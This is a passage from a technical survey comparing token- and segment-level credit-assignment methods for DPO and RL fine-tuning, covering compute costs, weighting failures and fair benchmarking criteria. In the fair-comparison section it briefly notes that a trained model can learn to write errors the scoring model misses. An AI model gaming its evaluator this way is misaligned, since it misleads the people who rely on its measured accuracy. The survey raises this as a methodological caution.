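Choosing the tokens by gradient adds the remaining 2.1 points. More than half of this comes from one coding test, HumanEval+, where GAW-PO scored 75.4% and the uniform weight 62.4%. On the other ten benchmarks, GAW-PO's average advantage was 1.0 point. Its HumanEval+ score also fell to 63.0% when tokens were compared with two average directions instead of one, but was 75.6% with four. These jumps may depend on something like the format of the code rather than on accurate credit assignment.

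### Extra models and passes

The table shows what each method needs beyond DPO's four units of computation per token. The totals for Se-DPO and GAW-PO come from measured times, and the others are estimates from the number of passes.

| Method | Extra models | Extra passes | Total relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDPO | none | none | about 1 |
| Se-DPO | a 65-parameter network | none | 1.07 |
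| AttentionPO | none | two forward passes as judge | 1.5 |
| TIS-DPO with prompts | none | two forward passes | 1.5 |
| TIS-DPO with fine-tuned models | two | their training, then one forward pass each | 2.25 |
| TGDPO | one DPO model | its training, then one forward pass | 2.25 |
| GAW-PO | none | one backward pass and two special forward passes | 2.6 |
| TIS-DPO with DPO-trained models | two DPO models | their training, then one forward pass each | 3.5 |

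Storing a separate gradient for every token would take far too much space. GAW-PO instead uses forward passes to compute how each token's log-probability changes along a given direction, and it measures gradients only in a small set of added parameters. Computing the token weights still took 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, but a developer who trains several models on the same pairs can reuse them. Anyone who already has a DPO model can run TGDPO with about 1.25 times the compute of DPO.

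### When the model believes the falsehood

In the Danube pair, the judge preferred the answer that mentioned the Adriatic, and DPO raised the probability of the sentence containing it more than that of any other sentence. The next table shows the weights computed from the log-ratios in that example, with each sentence treated as one token. For TGDPO, β is 0.1 and α is 0.5. For Se-DPO, the weights are proportional to the size of the implicit reward.

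| Response | Sentence | True? | Log-ratio | TGDPO | Se-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Rises in the Black Forest | yes | +4 | 1.20 | 0.8 |
| Chosen | Flows through four capitals | yes | +3 | 1.15 | 0.6 |
| Chosen | Empties into the Adriatic | no | +8 | 1.40 | 1.6 |
| Chosen | Second-longest river in Europe | yes | +5 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| Rejected | Starts in Germany | yes | −6 | 1.30 | 1.2 |
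| Rejected | Passes through ten countries | yes | −5 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| Rejected | Ends in the Black Sea | yes | −7 | 1.35 | 1.4 |
| Rejected | Longest river in Europe | no | −2 | 1.10 | 0.4 |

Both methods do the opposite of what one would want. They push the false claim about the Adriatic up the most and the true statement about the Black Sea down the most, and they penalise the false claim in the rejected response the least.

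GAW-PO could go wrong here too. A step towards "Adriatic" makes "Black Sea" less likely, so the alignment is negative and the true statement gets one of the larger penalties. The comparison with the average chosen response might still protect the statement, if the chosen response names the right sea in enough other pairs.

Se-DPO's formula treats low entropy as a sign of reliability, so it gives more weight to tokens where the reference model is confident, even if the model is wrong. If the reference model gives "Adriatic" 95% and "Black" 5%, the entropy is 0.20, compared with 1.39 for four equally likely tokens. Dividing by entropy gives a token in the first case seven times the weight for the same implicit reward.

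### The circularity objection

This example illustrates a general objection. TIS-DPO with trained models, TGDPO and Se-DPO take their weights from what a model has learned from the whole-response labels, and GAW-PO takes its weights from gradients on the same pairs. None of them adds outside information about which segment is wrong, so if the labels favour an error, the weights tend to favour it too.

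The signal is also weak. DPO gave nearly every token the same implicit reward in the example Jiang and colleagues plotted. *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* (2025) points out that learning accurate token rewards takes a lot of data, and that DPO penalises correct lines of code that follow a faulty one. Weights based on such rewards would carry that mistake into the next round of training.

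The signal is ambiguous without outside information. If a token in a rejected response has a high implicit reward, TGDPO treats it as a good token in a bad response and reduces the penalty. *TLRS-DPO* (2026), which computes a risk score for each token, treats the same high value as a sign that the model is too confident in poor text. Either interpretation can be right, depending on whether the token is faulty.

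The objection is weaker against AttentionPO and the version of TIS-DPO that uses prompts. A pretrained model may have learned from its training text that the Danube ends in the Black Sea, whatever the preference labels imply. Prompting it to compare the answers can bring in that knowledge, though attention shows only that a token influenced the verdict, not whether the token was correct.

The best reply is that weights can reduce noise without adding information. Suppose only one of ten tokens distinguishes a good response from a bad one. That token contributes a signal of 1, and each of the ten adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. With equal weights, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 3.2, and the sum has the right sign 62% of the time. Counting only the informative token raises this to 84%. That token can't be identified from a single pair, but a model trained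 on 60,000 pairs has learned which tokens tend to appear in rejected responses, and weights can apply what it learned to each pair. *PORT* (2026) targets noise directly, estimating token quality from the model's outputs across a batch of examples to limit the damage from mistaken labels.

GAW-PO's lead over uniform and random weights is some evidence for this reply, since all three versions learned from the same labels. But averaging removes only errors that vary at random from pair to pair. If judges regularly prefer confident but wrong answers, reducing noise makes the model learn those falsehoods faster.

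## How much of the gain survives a fair comparison

Papers on segment supervision usually report a gain over ordinary DPO, but their methods also tend to use new pairs, extra judgements from a stronger model, different settings or more computation, any of which can raise a score. A fair test changes only whether the loss uses the location of the faults.

### What has to stay the same

Whole-response DPO and the segment-level method should train the same model on the same response pairs. Otherwise, a gain from better pairs can be mistaken for a gain from a better loss. In RLHF-V, for example, ordinary DPO on the corrected pairs did almost as well as the full method. Shared-prefix methods can't be compared on identical pairs, because they change how the pairs are built. The nearest equivalent is to build whole-response pairs from the same candidates with the same judge, as Cui and colleagues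 did for dubbing.

Both methods should also use the same outside information. Suppose GPT-4 marks the first wrong step in 10,000 solutions. A step-level method uses those marks, while ordinary DPO gets only a verdict on each solution. If the step-level method wins, the cause may be the location of the errors or the extra judgement from GPT-4. Chaduvula and colleagues reduced hallucinations by swapping labels according to factuality, without locating any errors, which shows that extra judgement can be enough to improve results. A fair baseline would therefore use GPT-4's marks too, for instance to correct labels or drop doubtful pairs.

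A good control is to shuffle the segment labels within each response, which keeps the number of masked tokens or the set of weights the same but moves them to random positions. This control is needed because even a random mask can change training. In the Danube pair, the log-ratios of +20 and −20 gave a margin of 4 and a strength factor of 0.018. A mask that happened to remove half of each total would leave a margin of 2 and a factor of 0.12, so training would push the remaining tokens more than six times as hard. Any gain from that stronger push would not come from finding errors.

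Unequal tuning can produce a gain from luck alone. Suppose a new method is exactly as good as DPO, and the score of a single run has a standard deviation of 2 points. If researchers try 16 settings of the new method and report the best score, that score will beat DPO's average by about 3.5 points. A fair comparison requires a similar search for both methods and fresh runs of the chosen settings with several random seeds.

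A fair comparison should also count the labels, scorers and extra passes that a method requires. GAW-PO takes about 2.6 times as much computation as DPO, and a developer could use the difference to train with DPO on more pairs or search more widely for good settings.

The scorer that supplied the training labels should not also evaluate the trained model, because the model can learn to write errors that the scorer misses. For example, a scorer might catch eight of a model's ten false sentences before training but only four of ten afterwards, because the model's style has changed. The measured number of errors would halve even though the model still wrote ten false sentences. Mask-DPO's lead over DPO was nine points with the scorer that supplied its labels and two points with another.

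A comparison of error rates also needs a count of correct statements, because a model can raise its share of true statements while producing fewer true statements in total, as Mask-DPO's model did when writing biographies.

### Twenty losses under the same conditions

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) held many of these things fixed. The main experiment compared 20 losses, including DPO's, in the same training program. With each loss, Li trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct five times, using different random seeds, on pairs of the model's own answers to GSM8K problems. The table gives the results for DPO and for the two best and two worst variants.

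| Loss | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89% | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.0134 |
| DPOP | 53.62% | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.0189 |
| DPO | 49.76% | 2.27 | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.68% | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.0204 |
| SimPO | 38.23% | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two losses were equally good. With 19 comparisons, about one would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, so Li divided the threshold by 19, which gives 0.0026. Only SimPO's difference from DPO fell below this stricter threshold, and SimPO performed worse than DPO.

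Li's experiment suggests that a lead of a few points from a handful of runs is unreliable, which is a weaker claim than Li's conclusion that developers can safely use ordinary DPO. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain, but ORPO's gain of four points failed the test. Even with a spread as small as ORPO's, a variant would have needed a lead of about six points to pass. Most of the gains reported for segment-level methods are smaller than that. If the standard deviation is 2 points, detecting a real difference of 2 points with 80% probability takes about 17 runs of each method, even for a single comparison at the usual threshold.

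ORPO and DPO-Positive (DPOP) may well be better than DPO on this task. ORPO adds supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response to the preference loss, and both methods counteract likelihood displacement.

The study has two further weaknesses. Each loss ran with its published default settings, so a poor score may reflect settings that don't suit this model. A bug also fed the data in the same order for every seed. Li fixed the bug and repeated some of the other runs, but 12 of the 20 losses had ended with exactly the same training loss for all five seeds. Their accuracies still varied, and it is unclear why.

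### Rankings that change with model size

Li also compared a smaller set of methods on models of four sizes. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, KTO learns from individual responses labelled good or bad, and SimPO drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token. The last column counts answers in any recognisable format, while the others count only those in the expected format.

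| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, any format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

SimPO came last on the three smaller models and first on the largest, while supervised fine-tuning dropped from first at 1.5B and 3B to last at 7B. The largest model was trained with LoRA, but LoRA and full training gave similar results at 3B, so Li attributes the change in ranking to model size.

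Answer formatting explains much of the difference in scores. Under the looser rule for finding the answer, DPO ranked first at 7B and SimPO dropped to fourth. The untrained 3B model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the loose one, so much of what training changed on GSM8K was how the model wrote its answer. The scores of the five methods tested at 1.5B spanned 0.54 points on the harder MATH problems and 19.3 points on GSM8K. A segment-level method that wins on one small model and one benchmark may therefore be ahead because of formatting, and may lose its lead on a larger model.

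### What tuning does to a ranking

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned every method they compared. They tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each of eight losses, mainly on 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

The training procedure had a large effect on results. ORPO normally combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage, and this version won 14.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length. With supervised fine-tuning as a separate first stage, it won 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%. In a separate experiment, adding an adjustable β, which ORPO lacks, brought another 3.5 points. For a similar loss called ASFT, tuning β raised the win rate on a summarisation task by 43.4 points. Differences of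 this size are much larger than most of the gains that researchers attribute to a new loss.

On the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, the only feature of the loss itself that mattered consistently was whether it was pairwise or pointwise. *Pairwise* losses such as DPO's depend on the difference between the two responses' scores, while *pointwise* losses push the chosen score up and the rejected score down separately. On Arena-Hard, the four pairwise losses gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama win rates of 19.0% to 21.5%, and the four pointwise ones gave 13.5% to 17.3%. The two groups overlapped on the 3-billion-parameter model. Whether the score was a ratio to the reference model or the odds of the response made no consistent difference. SimPO, the worst loss in Li's 1.5B experiment, had the highest Arena-Hard result here, though on a different task and larger models.

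Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that some of the training with a pointwise loss is wasted on raising or lowering all the scores for a prompt together, which doesn't change their order.

Neither study tested a loss that uses segment labels or token weights, and neither varied whether the two responses in a pair share an opening. Their results show that a gain can easily come from tuning or chance, but they don't show that finer labels are useless. Even the finding about pairwise losses may not carry over, since Lin and Han's pointwise loss did much better than DPO on corrected solutions.

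### Treating the whole response as one action

Researchers disagree about fine-grained credit in reinforcement learning too. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPPO* that estimates of each token's value are too noisy for long reasoning. Their method, Sequence-Level PPO, uses a value model that takes only the problem as input and predicts the chance of solving it. Every token in a response then gets the same advantage, which is the final reward (1 or 0) minus that prediction.

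They blame PPO's instability on a "tail effect". In their plots, a token-level value model's scores for correct and incorrect solutions barely differed until the last few tokens, so the scores gave little guidance about the intermediate steps.

Their PPO baseline is also a weak test of fine-grained credit. It calculates a token's advantage as the final reward minus the prediction just before that token. In the simplest version of PPO, described in the first section, the advantage is the change in prediction from one token to the next. The earlier calculation of 17 × 6 shows the difference if we assume that the value model is perfect, the chance of success starts at 80%, and each step counts as one token.

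| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Change in prediction | PPO baseline | Sequence-Level PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 6 = 60 | 90% | +0.10 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| 7 × 6 = 48 | 5% | −0.85 | −0.90 | −0.80 |
| 60 + 48 = 108 | finished, wrong | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.80 |

Only the change in prediction identifies the error. The baseline penalises the sound first step almost as much as the error, and would need other, successful solutions to offset that penalty.

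Wang and colleagues trained two models that DeepSeek-R1 had taught to reason, and averaged their accuracy over five mathematics tests.

| Training | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 52.5% |
| PPO | 44.1% | 56.4% |
| GRPO, eight responses per problem | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| Sequence-Level PPO | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Sequence-Level PPO clearly beat PPO on the smaller model. Its lead over GRPO is small and is reported without a measure of variation between runs. The time saving is more striking, since it reached GRPO's best performance 5.9 times as fast by generating one response per problem instead of eight. Both methods give every token in a response the same advantage, so comparing them doesn't test whether assigning credit more finely helps.

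### Dividing a reward among sentences

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, agree that token-level credit can amplify noise, but propose sentences as an intermediate unit. Their method deletes one word at a time from a sentence and records how much a frozen reward model's score for the whole response changes. It uses these changes to estimate each sentence's influence and divides the response's reward accordingly. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens, within fixed limits.

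In conversations judged by GPT-4o-mini, the method beat ordinary RLHF in 58.1% of comparisons and lost 28.4% with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, it won 56.8% and lost 29.8%. GPT-4o-mini had not supplied the training rewards, so this is better evidence than a test scored by the reward model used in training.

Locating the important sentences explains little of the gain. On a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the full method won 53.3% of its comparisons and lost 38.3%. When every sentence received an equal share of the reward and only the split within each sentence varied, the method still won 51.4% and lost 38.8%.

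The full method also took 81.5% more time per step. All methods ran for the same number of steps, so ordinary RLHF could have run about 1.8 times as many steps in the same time. The evidence for greater stability is mixed. In the first thousand steps, the average jump in the training objective fell from 0.011 to 0.001, but the reported standard deviations were larger than this difference. The model moved slightly further from the reference model than under ordinary RLHF, and its rewards varied more than twice as much.

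### Weighting tokens by the reward model's gradient

The best control comes from Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*. Their method, DATC, starts from GRPO's single advantage *A* for a response of *T* tokens. It uses the reward model's gradient to estimate $d_t$, how much the score would rise if token *t* became more likely, and sets the weight

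$$w_t = T\,\frac{e^{A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{A d_k/\tau}}$$

The number τ controls how uneven the weights are. They average 1, and in the main experiments they stay between 0.25 and 4. In a badly rated response that named Google after too few clues, "Google" got a large weight, so training pushed its probability down more strongly than that of the words around it. The method can't change whether training raises or lowers a token's probability, so a false word in a well-rated response still becomes more likely.

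| Starting model | AlpacaEval, GRPO | AlpacaEval, DATC | Arena-Hard, GRPO | Arena-Hard, DATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 37.4% | 49.6% | 28.5% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 72.8% | 73.7% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 9.7% | 12.6% | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 21.6% | 27.1% | 8.4% | 9.4% |

DATC's figures are averages of three runs, while GRPO's have no measure of variation. The gains on the instruction-tuned Qwen model are smaller than the standard deviation of DATC's runs, but on the base version they are about ten times as large.

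Hu and colleagues then shuffled the weights within each response on that base model. Scores fell to 32.6% on AlpacaEval and 27.0% on Arena-Hard, both below plain GRPO. Uneven weights alone were harmful, so the gain depended on putting them on the right tokens. DATC needed only 5.7% to 9.1% more GPU time than GRPO, but GRPO already uses a reward model, which DPO would have to add.

Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, ran similar controls without a reward model. They blanked out parts of a solution, measured how much less likely the final answer became, and gave the most influential parts more weight. On GSM8K this improved three small models by 0.8 to 1.1 points over equal weights, though only one gain was statistically significant at the end of training. Random weights gave no consistent gain, and reversed weights did worse than equal ones on all three models.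 The method needed 32% to 74% more computation and did not help with code, where a correct result depends on many parts at once.

### Why these results differ

The papers test different kinds of fine-grained credit. PPO's value model must learn the value of each partial solution during training, from a single reward given after thousands of tokens. S2T-RLHF and DATC query a reward model already trained on many human preferences, and their responses are much shorter. DATC's answers averaged about 500 tokens in one setting, while Wang and colleagues allowed solutions of up to 8,192 tokens.

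The methods also differ in how much damage a bad estimate can do. DATC keeps the sign of the response's advantage and caps each weight, so a noisy estimate can only make an update stronger or weaker, whereas a value model's error can turn a reward into a penalty. The results are compatible because finer credit can help when a good scorer supplies it and its effect on the update is limited, but can fail when a model has to learn it from sparse outcomes. A direct test would compare DATC with Sequence-Level PPO on the same task.

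One of Li's results is weaker evidence for finer credit than it appears. A token-level version of GRPO reached 58.0% on GSM8K with a 1.5B model, against 39.6% for GSPO, a sequence-level version. But both methods give every token in a response the same advantage, and differ in whether they clip updates token by token or for the whole response. GSPO's score also came from a checkpoint after only one of three epochs.

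### The segment-level DPO methods against the criteria

The table shows each method's closest comparison with ordinary DPO. For fine-grained DPO, the closest baseline was a reward model trained on the same labels.

| Method | Did the baseline use the same information? | Was the grader separate from the labeller? | Main gap in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained DPO | yes | yes, people | no DPO baseline |
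| RLHF-V | yes | yes, people | too few test answers |
| Mask-DPO | only to choose pairs | for one of two graders | small gain with the separate grader |
| 2D-DPO | no | partly, a related GPT-4 model | extra judgements from GPT-4o |
| SSPO | yes | no, the same timing measure | different number of comparisons |
| ALPO | yes | yes, other models | different selection of lines |
| Step-DPO | no | yes, known answers | different pairs |
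| Full-Step-DPO | no | yes, known answers | different pairs and a trained scorer |
| SDPO | no | no, GPT-4o did both | a single test run |
| Se-DPO | yes | yes, other models | DPO scores probably reused |
| GAW-PO | yes | yes, known answers | unequal learning rates and compute |
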